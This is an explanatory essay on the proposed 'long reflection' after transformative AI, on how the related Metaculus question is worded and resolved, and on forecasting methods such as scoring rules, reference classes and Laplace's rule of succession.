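# Forecasting a Long Reflection on Values After Transformative AI, and How Community Forecasts Are Formed

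## The long reflection and the basic terms of forecasting

A long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once it is safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before it takes steps it cannot undo. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who worked together at Oxford, have promoted the idea since 2018. Most of the discussion has taken place within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a single forecast, has a question about a long reflection after transformative AI. In November 2025 the forecast stood at 5%, with 31 forecasters.

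That number is hard to interpret without a clear idea of the event, which its proponents have described in rather different ways. It also helps to know what a probability means for something that can happen at most once.

### The first statements

MacAskill came to the idea through moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral views are correct. In January 2018, Wiblin and Harris published an interview with him, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, which opens with the example of Immanuel Kant. Kant was an early proponent of democracy and international cooperation, but he also thought women had no place in civil society. If careful thinkers of the past were so badly wrong, people today are probably making equally serious mistakes, and a civilisation that spread to the stars now would take its mistakes with it.

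MacAskill's answer in the interview was to wait. People would first reduce the risk of extinction to basically zero. By then they would also have far better technology, far greater intelligence and a much fuller understanding of the world. They would then spend tens of thousands of years on the question of what has value, without moving to the stars or building civilisation in one particular way. He pictured perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. The idea appealed to him partly because people who disagree about the best future might still agree on this as the next goal.

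Ord made the idea part of a larger plan in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects). He proposed that humanity first reach "existential security", then hold the long reflection, and then act on the result. Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The second condition matters because even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if it persists for long enough, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security* explains.

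The longer the reflection in the second stage is expected to last, the safer the first stage must make humanity. If the yearly risk is a constant r, the chance of surviving N years is (1 − r)^N. At a risk of one in a thousand per year, humanity has about a 74% chance of surviving three centuries and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 years. For a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years, people would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in 95,000.

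*For A Deep Reflection* reproduces the passage from Ord's book that names the long reflection. In it, Ord imagines a humanity with "room to breathe", free to compare the futures open to it and decide which would best realise its potential. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that the ultimate aim is a final answer about the best kind of future, though he does not think people need the whole answer before they move on.

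The *GPI research agenda version 2.1*, released by Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in October 2020, describes the long reflection as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation, possibly with improved cognitive ability, dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value. It lists as open questions whether humanity is in, or is likely to reach, a situation that would warrant such a period, and how anyone would implement it. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

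### How the versions differ

The most visible difference is in how long the reflection would last. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry lists published figures ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" through the institute's tens of thousands of years to the million years that MacAskill mentioned in a second interview in September 2018. MacAskill's own figure changed by a factor of a hundred within nine months. He hedged both times, so it makes sense to treat his numbers as illustrations of scale rather than estimates.

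He reasons from proportion. Wiblin suggested, half in jest, that a person should spend at least 0.1% of their time thinking about their values before they commit to a career. For a species with a billion years ahead of it, 0.1% is a million years. The 10,000-year version uses only one part in 100,000 of that future, or about seven hours of an eighty-year life. Ord bases the length more on what the task requires. He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries before major irreversible changes, and he would allow longer for projects such as settling other galaxies, where the journey alone takes millions of years.

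Who would take part in the long reflection has received less attention. MacAskill's ten billion debaters sound like the entire population of the planet, and a reader of MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), a post that collected most of the early statements, asked what would happen to people with no interest in philosophy. MichaelA doubted that MacAskill meant everyone, and suggested that he might have meant the ten billion people suited to the work, out of a larger population, or might have counted people who contribute indirectly by keeping the economy going. MichaelA also suspected that the long reflection would take under 10,000 years.

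In Ord's less strange picture, life and progress in most areas would carry on. He compares the period to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects spanned several centuries and many fields. When Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the 2018 interview, asked him whether the period might just look like politics, he replied that current political discourse falls well short of the standard he has in mind. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, not just a truce between whichever groups hold power at the time.

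MacAskill's first version comes close to a general halt on irreversible acts, at least for space settlement. Ord would decide case by case. He thinks that before each bold step that might lock in part of the long-term future, people should be confident in the broad shape of what they are aiming at. MichaelA reads this as leaving people free to do anything minor, or anything they already have very good reason to think right. Ord also considers keeping options open as a guiding principle, but notes that some options, such as deliberate extinction, would destroy all the others. He suggests that society could delay its ability to choose such options, or require a large supermajority, much as countries do when they amend a constitution.

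The last difference concerns AI. In the September 2018 interview, MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy alongside people. The AIs would supply arguments and perhaps create new experiences that bear on moral questions, while humans kept the final judgement or handed it over gradually, maybe over a very long time. He thought it reckless to build obedient AIs that run the economy and then simply tell them to work out what is right and do it.

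The reflection could also take only years. Ten billion people debating for 10,000 years would put in 100 trillion person-years of thought. If AI systems could do a thousand times as much useful thinking per year as those ten billion people, they would match that total in a decade. This possibility is about as old as the idea of a long reflection. The institute's researchers cited a 2018 draft by Greg Lewis titled "The not-so-Long Reflection?" in an earlier version of their agenda. But the calculation assumes that thinking is the bottleneck. If humans have to follow the arguments, dispute them with each other and change their minds, the reflection can go no faster than they do. Whether a decade of machine-assisted work would count as a long reflection is partly a matter of definition, and a forecaster needs to know the answer before giving a number.

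### Transformative AI and lock-in

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition concerns effects rather than how the systems work, many narrow systems could qualify together, while a very capable system that nobody used would not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to AI that can do most intellectual work roughly as well as people can, but the threshold varies so much that its meaning in a forecast depends on the question's written criteria. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain.

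Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Examples would be a dictatorship that could stay in power indefinitely, or machines that ran the world according to goals people had built into them and resisted correction. Lock-in need not be bad. Ord's plan relies on a small amount of it, since existential security involves a lasting commitment to avoid catastrophe. He would prefer even that commitment to be very hard to overturn rather than strictly permanent.

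MacAskill thinks the matter is urgent because transformative AI could bring the irreversible decisions forward. *Viatopia* (2026), his essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, compares the arrival of superintelligence to the evolution of *Homo sapiens* and argues that people will make decisions during the transition that could set the course of the future indefinitely. Without some idea of where they want to go, they would get whatever markets and geopolitical rivalry happen to produce. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he had come to take seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, and even more seriously an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capabilities with fast technological change soon after. If that is right, the choices he hoped in 2018 to postpone for thousands of years could come up within the lifetimes of people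 now living.

### MacAskill's writing of 2025 and 2026

In his recent work, MacAskill treats the long reflection as one option among several. He published the essay series *Better Futures* in August 2025, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill* page. According to Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the first essay claims that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as ensuring its survival. In the second, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best possible future is a narrow target. If so, safety and prosperity alone would not be enough to reach it.

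The *Viatopia* essay followed on 7 January 2026. MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who has not yet chosen a career. He suggests that it might include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to coordinate and avoid war, a wide range of open options, and public debate in which better arguments win out over time. He describes the long reflection as one proposal for what a viatopia would look like. The world could reach a viatopia without holding a long reflection, so a low probability for a long reflection does not imply an equally low one for the kind of future MacAskill hopes for.

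He went further in an interview that Wiblin recorded on 6 February 2026, emphasizing questions over answers: how widely people should share power, whether AIs and future generations should have a say, when the major decisions should happen, and by what procedure. In 2018 he had wanted to postpone the big decisions, but he now acknowledged arguments for making some of them quite early. He liked the comparison with the US Constitutional Convention, where about 40 people debated for around three months and locked in a set of procedures that left room for experiment and later change.

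His expectations about the outcome have shifted too. In the September 2018 interview he hoped that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He also considered giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade, but he worried that many of them would miss the right answer. By 2026 he had moved much closer to this second idea. He told 80,000 Hours that he was very unsure how far people would converge, and that the most promising route was compromise through trade between groups with different values. Someone who mainly wants to preserve the Earth and someone who wants to fill distant star systems with happy lives could both get nearly everything they want. On this view a reflection could succeed without ending in agreement, which would make it harder for an observer to tell when it was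 over.

### Probability, odds and scores

When an event repeats, people can estimate its probability by counting how often it happens. There are no past long reflections to count, so a probability here has to be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. In betting terms, a person whose probability is 5% should think that a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth $5, setting aside the long wait for the money. Two people with different information can hold different probabilities without either making a mistake, but each person's own probabilities have to be consistent. Anyone who gives 5% to a long reflection happening has to give 95% to it not happening.

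Odds express the same belief as a ratio: the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 5% gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. Odds make it easy to include new evidence. Suppose governments sign a treaty to hold back space settlement, and a forecaster thinks such a treaty is twice as likely in worlds heading for a long reflection as in worlds that are not. The forecaster doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%.

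A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming another has occurred. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the assumed event. If a forecaster gives 60% to transformative AI by 2060, and 3% to transformative AI by 2060 with a long reflection after it, then their probability of the reflection given transformative AI by 2060 is 3/60, or 5%. The forecaster could honestly answer "3%" or "5%", depending on the wording of the question.

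A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Suppose 12 of 40 past treaty negotiations produced a treaty in force within ten years. The base rate is then 30%, which is a sensible starting point for forecasting a new negotiation. But if the new negotiation concerns weapons, and only 2 of the 10 weapons negotiations among the 40 succeeded, the narrower class gives 20%. Both classes are defensible. The choice is harder for a long reflection because it is not obvious where to look for a reference class.

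Forecasts are scored once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best possible value is zero, and higher scores are better. The table gives both scores for three forecasts, using natural logarithms.

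| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is p and reports q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p.

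The Brier score and the log score treat rare events differently. A forecaster who believes 5% but reports 1% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0016, the square of the 0.04 gap, and detecting so small a difference would take a great many questions. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a log score of minus infinity, and their average log score stays at minus infinity however well they forecast afterward.

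## Stating the event so that a forecast can be settled

The Metaculus question is titled "Five years after AGI, will a 'long reflection' be underway?" It belongs to a series of 33 questions that the platform opened on 22 July 2024 with a "Focus Week", an experiment in having users think about one subject together. According to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), poor planning for a world with AGI could lock humanity into a downward course, and wise planning might help people make the most of the future. The series has no prize money and runs until 2 January 2036.

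Forecasters in the series should assume that AGI has not caused human extinction, unless a question's text says otherwise. This changes little for most of them. On a sister question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* by will_aldred (2024), the community forecast was about 2% in late 2025. The assumption matters much more for pessimists. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the post that announced the series, gives its writer's "p(doom)", informally the probability of an AI catastrophe, as around 60%. A forecaster who thought extinction 60% likely, and a long reflection 2% likely overall, should divide 2% by the 40% chance of survival and enter 5%.

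The person who announced the week wanted written reasoning at least as much as numbers. They thought people should basically defer to the community's forecast on short-term geopolitical questions, but on some long-term ones they wanted to see forecasters' reasoning before giving the result much weight. They hoped to follow the week with an essay contest that would produce concrete stories about the future. They left Metaculus soon afterwards, and thought the contest had become less likely.

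The 5% comes from a November 2025 copy of another page in the series, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* by will_aldred (2024). That page lists the long-reflection question among similar ones, with its title, percentage and number of forecasters, but without its resolution criteria, the written rules by which Metaculus settles a question. Without those rules, nobody can tell whether the 31 forecasters had in mind a worldwide halt on irreversible acts or just an unusually serious public debate.

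### What the criteria have to decide

The word "underway" means that a long reflection counts only if it is in progress five years after AGI. One that began in the eighth year would not count, nor would one that began in the second year and collapsed in the fourth, or one that people completed with AI's help by the third. Forecasters would give a very different number if asked whether a long reflection will ever happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that one ever begins, a 20% chance that it begins within five years of AGI if it begins at all, and a five-in-six chance that it is still going at the five-year mark if it starts that early. This person should answer 30% to the open-ended question and 5% to the Metaculus one.

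People living through a long reflection might not recognise it. Ord compares it to the Renaissance, which got its standard name mostly from nineteenth-century historians. A question writer can avoid this problem by requiring something visible at the time, such as a treaty or an institution, but the question will then miss a reflection that happens without one.

The definition must also set the share of humanity that has to take part. MacAskill's ten billion debaters suggest a very high threshold, while Ord's picture, in which ordinary life carries on, suggests a much lower one. Counting individuals would require a worldwide survey and a decision about whether an evening's argument about ethics qualifies. Governments are easier to count, but the exact threshold still matters. China and India together have about 35% of the world's population, so they could block an agreement if its parties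 had to represent two-thirds of that population, but not if they had to represent half.

Restraint is hard to define because humanity already refrains from things it can't yet do, such as settling another star system. That shouldn't count as evidence of a long reflection, so the question writer has to pick an act that somebody could otherwise carry out fairly soon, and require a rule against it. Space settlement was MacAskill's main example in 2018, but handing permanent control of a government to AI systems might become possible first. Restraint is especially hard to define in Ord's version, in which society decides case by case. If society lets a big project go ahead, people may have thought it through and approved, or they may have given up on reflecting.

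Finally, someone has to decide whether what happened fits the question's wording. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and they follow the resolution criteria. The background section on a question's page is meant to help forecasters, and the criteria take precedence where the two conflict. Explaining the long reflection in the background is therefore not enough if the criteria leave the term undefined.

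### A strict version and a loose version

A strict set of criteria might read as follows.

> This question resolves Yes if, on the fifth anniversary of AGI, a treaty is in force whose stated purpose is to give humanity time to work out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps. The parties must include every country where a company or government operates AGI, and must together have at least two-thirds of the world's population. The treaty must forbid at least one irreversible act that some party could otherwise carry out within ten years, and must give a named body the power to enforce the ban. Otherwise, the question resolves No.

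A loose set might be much shorter.

> This question resolves Yes if, on the fifth anniversary of AGI, an international body founded after AGI has members from at least 50 countries, has the stated task of advising on humanity's long-term values, and has met within the past year. Otherwise, it resolves No.

Suppose AGI arrives in March 2030. Two years later the United Nations sets up a Commission on Human Values. Delegates come from 140 countries, philosophers and religious leaders give evidence, millions of people join the hearings online, and the commission publishes a report every year. It has no power to halt anything, so when a company launches a probe in 2034 that is designed to copy itself on reaching another star, the commission can only object. In March 2035 the loose version resolves Yes and the strict version resolves No.

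By MacAskill's 2018 description, this is not a long reflection, because an irreversible step went ahead while people were still talking. Someone thinking of the Renaissance might be less sure. A forecaster could reasonably give 30% to a commission of this kind and 1% to the treaty, so the wording could change their answer by a factor of thirty. If they entered 30% expecting the loose criteria, but the administrators resolved the question No under the strict ones, their Brier score would be 0.09. If they had understood the question and entered 1%, it would have been 0.0001.

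This is why Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will be less informative. Suppose 20 of the 31 forecasters read the long-reflection question strictly and entered 1%, while the other 11 read it loosely and entered 30%. The median forecast would be 1%, which would not show the disagreement.

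The loose version also needs the phrase "founded after AGI", because otherwise an existing ethics committee might satisfy the criteria before the question opened. Metaculus had a similar problem with a question on whether Facebook would introduce a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations. Metaculus later learned that Facebook already had such a feature when the question opened, and resolved the question as ambiguous.

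### Ambiguity, annulment and resolution councils

Metaculus can end a question without a Yes or a No in two ways. It resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, for instance because news reports conflict or an expected data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or when one of the question's key assumptions has turned out to be false. Before April 2023 it used "ambiguous" for both. Nobody receives a score in either case.

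If several governments held secret talks about halting space settlement, and reports disagreed about whether they had reached a deal, the long-reflection question might resolve as ambiguous. The UN commission would more likely lead to annulment if the criteria used the term "long reflection" without defining it, because everyone would know what the commission had done but still disagree about whether it counted.

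Annulment affects what forecasters should enter. Suppose that of 100 equally likely futures, 4 clearly contain a long reflection, 56 clearly do not, and 40 are so debatable that Metaculus would annul the question. The chance of a clear long reflection is 4%. But a forecaster gets no score in the 40 debatable futures, so the forecast with the best expected score is 4/60, or about 6.7%. The more debatable futures there are, the further apart these two numbers can be.

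Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They built a system in which AI agents draft forecasting questions and other agents discard the vague or trivial ones, which reduced 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions. An expert forecaster checked 100 of these and found that three still needed annulling. In all three cases the data needed to resolve the question was unavailable, once because of a US government shutdown and twice because the permitted sources did not publish it. The system's questions concerned events at most about three months away. The annulment rate for questions about the state of moral deliberation in the 2030s is probably much higher than 8%.

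A question about whether a long reflection will ever happen could resolve Yes at any time, but administrators could never resolve it No. Metaculus warns authors that questions whose only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment give forecasters bad incentives. Forecasters would receive a score only if the event happened, so anyone who noticed this would enter something close to 100%, however unlikely they thought the event was.

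The usual remedy is to set a deadline and resolve the question as No if the criteria have not been met by then. This favors No, because a reflection that is real but hard to document would also resolve that way. Part of a low forecast may therefore reflect the difficulty of proving the event rather than doubt that it will happen. Metaculus accepts this kind of imbalance in some circumstances, provided that there is a clear way to reach each answer.

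When an important question is hard to word precisely, Metaculus sometimes appoints a resolution council, a person or group identified in the criteria who chooses the answer that best fits the question. Metaculus reserves councils for questions it thinks could be in the top 1% for impact. It may replace a member who is no longer available, which is useful when the answer could be more than a decade away.

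A council could settle the case of the UN commission, but forecasters would then have to predict the council's ruling as well as events in the world. If the commission has a 30% chance of existing, and the council has a 10% chance of accepting it as a long reflection, that possibility alone adds three percentage points, which would be most of a 5% forecast. The council's membership would also matter, because people who know MacAskill's early interviews might insist on restraint where a panel of diplomats would not.

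### Which AGI starts the clock

The introduction to the series uses "AGI" without defining it. The obvious candidate is the definition in Metaculus's own question about when the first general AI system will arrive, but this is a guess, because the introduction does not refer to that question. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a copy of the question's criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

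Under these criteria, a single system must do four things. It must pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a human. It must use robotic equipment to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, following instructions written for humans. It must average at least 90% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems in a test set on the first attempt.

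The copy on Manifold requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test, in addition to the 90% average. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has only the 90% average. Metaculus may have edited the question, as its administrators can do when criteria are inconsistent or unclear. If an author defines AGI by pointing to another question, any later edits to that question also apply to the author's definition.

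A demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers", or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can establish that a system qualifies. Whichever comes first decides the matter, but the official date is the day someone first described the system publicly. The five-year period could therefore start before anyone knows that the system qualifies. If the committee decided in 2033 that a system first described publicly in 2030 had met the criteria, only two years of the period would remain.

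None of the four tests measures AI's effect on the world, so AGI in this sense need not arrive at the same time as transformative AI. AI systems could take over most office work and scientific research while robots still struggled with the model car. The forecast's clock might then start years after the transformation began. A system could also pass every test in a laboratory but have little effect outside it for some time. A Manifold user who suspected that the criteria were too easy set up a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, and promised to settle it by whether they felt comfortable calling the system that met them AGI. The market stood at 76% for "too weak", but so little play money was at stake that the figure is very weak evidence.

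### The closing date

The questions on philosophical competence and extinction are scheduled to close and resolve on 1 January 2036. So is *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* by will_aldred (2024). The long-reflection question very probably has the same dates, since the whole series ends a day later. The five-year mark would come before the question closes only if AGI arrived before 1 January 2031.

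In October 2026, the Metaculus community's median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, which put half of the community's probability before that day. The 54 days from then until 1 January 2031 add about one percentage point, assuming the probability is spread evenly between the median and the quartile on either side. This leaves about 49% on dates from 1 January 2031 onward, which are too late.

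The fit was worse when the long-reflection question stood at 5%. At the end of October 2025, an older AI question by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) showed a median of June 2033 for general AI. An August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of July 2032. The last column of the table shows the result of the same even spreading for all three copies.

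| Date of copy | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Chance of AGI before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 28 Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 | about 42% |
| October 2025 | 13 Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | about 37% |
| October 2026 | 26 Mar 2028 | 8 Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | about 51% |

A different definition of AGI would also change the result. Metaculus has a separate question about the first "weakly general" AI system, which has to meet a lower standard. In October 2026 the community's median forecast was 3 September 2027, with a 75% chance of a date before November 2029. If the series uses this weaker definition, less than a quarter of the probability falls too late.

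How much this matters depends on whether the 2036 date is binding. Metaculus describes the listed resolution date as "often nothing more than an approximation", used for purposes such as sorting questions. It also says that some questions must resolve on the listed date, and that authors must always state the relevant period in the text. If AGI arrives after 2030, there are three plausible ways to treat the long-reflection question, and the 5% means something different under each.

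The administrators could wait, in which case the 5% is the chance that a long reflection is underway five years after AGI, whenever AGI comes. But forecasting might still stop at the start of 2036 unless someone moves the closing date. If no one did and AGI arrived in 2034, people would have made their last forecasts at least three years before the outcome.

Whoever resolves the question could annul it in 2036 if five years had not yet passed since AGI arrived. The 5% forecast would then apply only to cases where AGI comes before 2031, when governments would have the least time to prepare.

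The question could instead resolve No if AGI comes too late. The 5% would then account for that possibility, so it would imply a higher chance of a long reflection if AGI comes in time. That chance would be 5/37, or about 14%, with the October 2025 timing, and 5/51, or about 10%, with the October 2026 timing.

Metaculus seems most likely to keep the question open, because the title presupposes that AGI has arrived, and a single date shared by questions as different as extinction and nuclear deterrence looks like a default setting for the series. Resolving No seems least likely, because Metaculus normally annuls a question when its assumption fails. An author could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the criteria: the question stays open until five years after AGI, and Metaculus annuls it if AGI has not arrived by 2100.

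## Choosing a starting probability when nothing similar has happened

Once the criteria are settled, a forecaster needs a starting probability that later evidence can raise or lower. The usual advice is to start with the outside view, an estimate based on how often similar things have happened, rather than the inside view, an estimate based on the details of the case. A couple planning a kitchen renovation take the inside view when they add up the days each job should take, and the outside view when they ask how long their neighbours' renovations took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in the 1970s that people rely too much on the details, and so underestimate the cost, length and risk of their plans.

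The starting probability also determines how strong the later evidence has to be. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a founder who says their startup will be the next Google. There may be millions of startups, and almost none become anything like Google, so the founder needs very good evidence that this one is different.

Karnofsky then applies the same test to his own claim that the present century has a 15–30% chance of being the most important in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the starting probability for any one of them is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation will last for billions of years, the starting probability is below 1 in 10 million. If there is a 10% chance that people launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, any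 given century in that period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which they do it. These outside views of roughly the same claim differ by a factor of over 10,000.

### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and each can give a different rate. A long reflection after AGI would be a response to a technological upheaval, an example of worldwide cooperation, and a philosopher's proposal that all of humanity adopted. International agreements are common, but humanity has never adopted a philosopher's plan for its next 10,000 years. Choosing between such classes is called the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn wrote about in the 1860s.

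Philosophers often raise the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is the rate at which something happens in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most of the rival views have the same difficulty. If probabilities are degrees of belief and the only rule is that they must be consistent, people can assign them without choosing a class. But then 95% for a long reflection is as acceptable as 5%, and neither number is much use as a guide to action. If their beliefs must also fit observed frequencies, people still have to choose a class.

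Hájek thinks that an event has no single probability, only a probability given some description of it, so two descriptions can give different numbers without contradiction. He concedes that this leaves open which description to use when making a decision.

An insurance company with millions of drivers can largely avoid choosing a reference class by hand. It can try many ways of grouping the drivers and keep the ones that predict claims well. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* defends this approach for systems that make a great many predictions, but acknowledges that statistical tools cannot settle the right class for an individual case. A long reflection is an individual case, and there is no large set of other long reflections against which to test a grouping of past events.

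*Multitudinous outside views* concludes that people recommend the outside view because they distrust judgments about the details, but that deciding which past events are similar enough to count is also such a judgment. It still seems worth making that judgment openly, so that if one forecaster counts peace treaties and another counts technological revolutions, they can at least see where they disagree.

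### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose a forecaster picks a class of ten past upheavals, none of which led to a long reflection. The observed rate is zero, but ten failures don't justify certainty that the eleventh upheaval won't lead to one. After s successes in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule follows from assuming that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success and that, before the first trial, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This is equivalent to choosing p by dropping a point at random on a line from 0 to 1, then running each trial by dropping another random point and counting a success if it lands to the left of p. After n trials, the line has n + 1 points, with n + 2 gaps between and around them. The next point is equally likely to land in any of the gaps, because all the points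 are dropped in the same way and any left-to-right order is equally likely. If s trials have succeeded, there are s points to the left of p and therefore s + 1 gaps to its left. The next trial succeeds if its point lands in one of those gaps, so the probability of success is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

With no successes, the formula becomes 1/(n + 2). After ten upheavals without a long reflection, the probability of one at the next upheaval is 1/12, or 8.3%. After fifty, it is 1/52, or 1.9%.

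A forecaster could also count years. Organised states have existed for roughly 5,000 years, and no year has contained a long reflection. The chance of getting through the next five years without one is 5001/5002 × 5002/5003 × 5003/5004 × 5004/5005 × 5005/5006, which simplifies to 5001/5006. The chance of a long reflection in those years is therefore about 0.1%. That is around 80 times lower than the answer from ten upheavals, although both counts cover much of the same history and neither contains a long reflection.

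The yearly count treats the five years after AGI like any other five years in history. The count of upheavals allows for AGI being unusual, but requires the forecaster to decide what counts as an upheaval. A list of ten might contain farming, the first states, the world religions, printing, the European conquest of the Americas, the French Revolution, the industrial revolution, the world wars, nuclear weapons and the internet. Another historian could easily list fifty. Someone who takes Ord's comparison with the Renaissance literally might also say that the spread of printing did coincide with a long reflection. One success in ten gives 2/12, or about 17%.

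The length of a trial is arbitrary, but it can also affect the result, especially when the record is short. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to the early years of AI research, which began in earnest in 1956. With one-year trials, the rule would have given a 91% probability in 1956 of AGI within ten years. Two-year trials would have given 83%, and one-month trials 99%.

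*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for this. If something has not happened in n years, the corrected chance that it happens in the next m years is m/(m + n), whatever the unit of time. For 5,000 years of states this still gives 0.1%, because the length of the trials hardly matters when the record is that long. But the forecaster still has to choose when to start counting. A worldwide reflection was hardly possible before there were worldwide institutions, so a forecaster might start from 1945, when the United Nations was founded, which gives 5/86, or 5.8%. Starting from 2018, when MacAskill first promoted the idea, gives 5/13, or 38%.

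Few people would believe the 38%. Laplace's rule starts every event at 50% and lowers the probability as failures accumulate, but eight years is too short a record to lower it much. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives this as the reason the rule tends to exaggerate the chance of unprecedented events. The 8.3% has the same problem. Before the first of the ten upheavals, the rule would have given a 91% chance that at least one of them would lead to a long reflection, a figure few historians would have accepted.

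Zabell (1989), a history of the dispute over the rule, begins with a finite version that avoids a continuous range of values for p. If there will only ever be 100 upheavals, and every possible number of long reflections among them is equally likely, the chance for the eleventh after ten failures is still 1 in 12. The rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that this assumption can be replaced by a judgment that the trials are interchangeable, so that their order makes no difference. Either assumption is doubtful for upheavals. The first farmers could not have organised a discussion with people on other continents, so their failure to hold a long reflection is weak evidence about the next century.

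The rule may also be too generous, because it gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. Perhaps large societies never hold off from tempting opportunities for the sake of philosophy. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1932 that people should reserve some of their starting belief for such extreme possibilities. If a forecaster puts half their belief on "this never happens" and spreads the other half evenly over the values of p, the chance after n failures is 1/(n + 2)². After ten upheavals without a success, that is 1/144, or 0.7%, compared with 8.3% under the ordinary rule. Even with only 10% on "never", the chance falls to 3.8%.

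### Semi-informative priors

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, to estimate when AGI might arrive. His figures for AGI are now mainly of historical interest, but the method works for other events that have never happened. It keeps Laplace's way of learning from failures but replaces the 50% starting point with a probability the forecaster has thought about. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses general knowledge about the kind of event but nothing about how close it is.

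The forecaster chooses when to start counting, what counts as a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the probability. The name comes from reading Laplace's formula as if people had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real trials began.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson prefers v between 0.5 and 1. In his example, a project has a 1 in 100 chance of success in its first year and then fails for 50 years. With 0.1 virtual successes, the yearly chance would drop to 1 in 600, which he finds too steep because 50 failures would not be very surprising. With 10, it would barely change, to 1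 in 105. With one, it would fall to 1 in 150.

The next table applies the formula to a long reflection, with upheavals as trials and one virtual success.

| Chance for the first upheaval | After 10 failures | After 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.48% | 0.40% |

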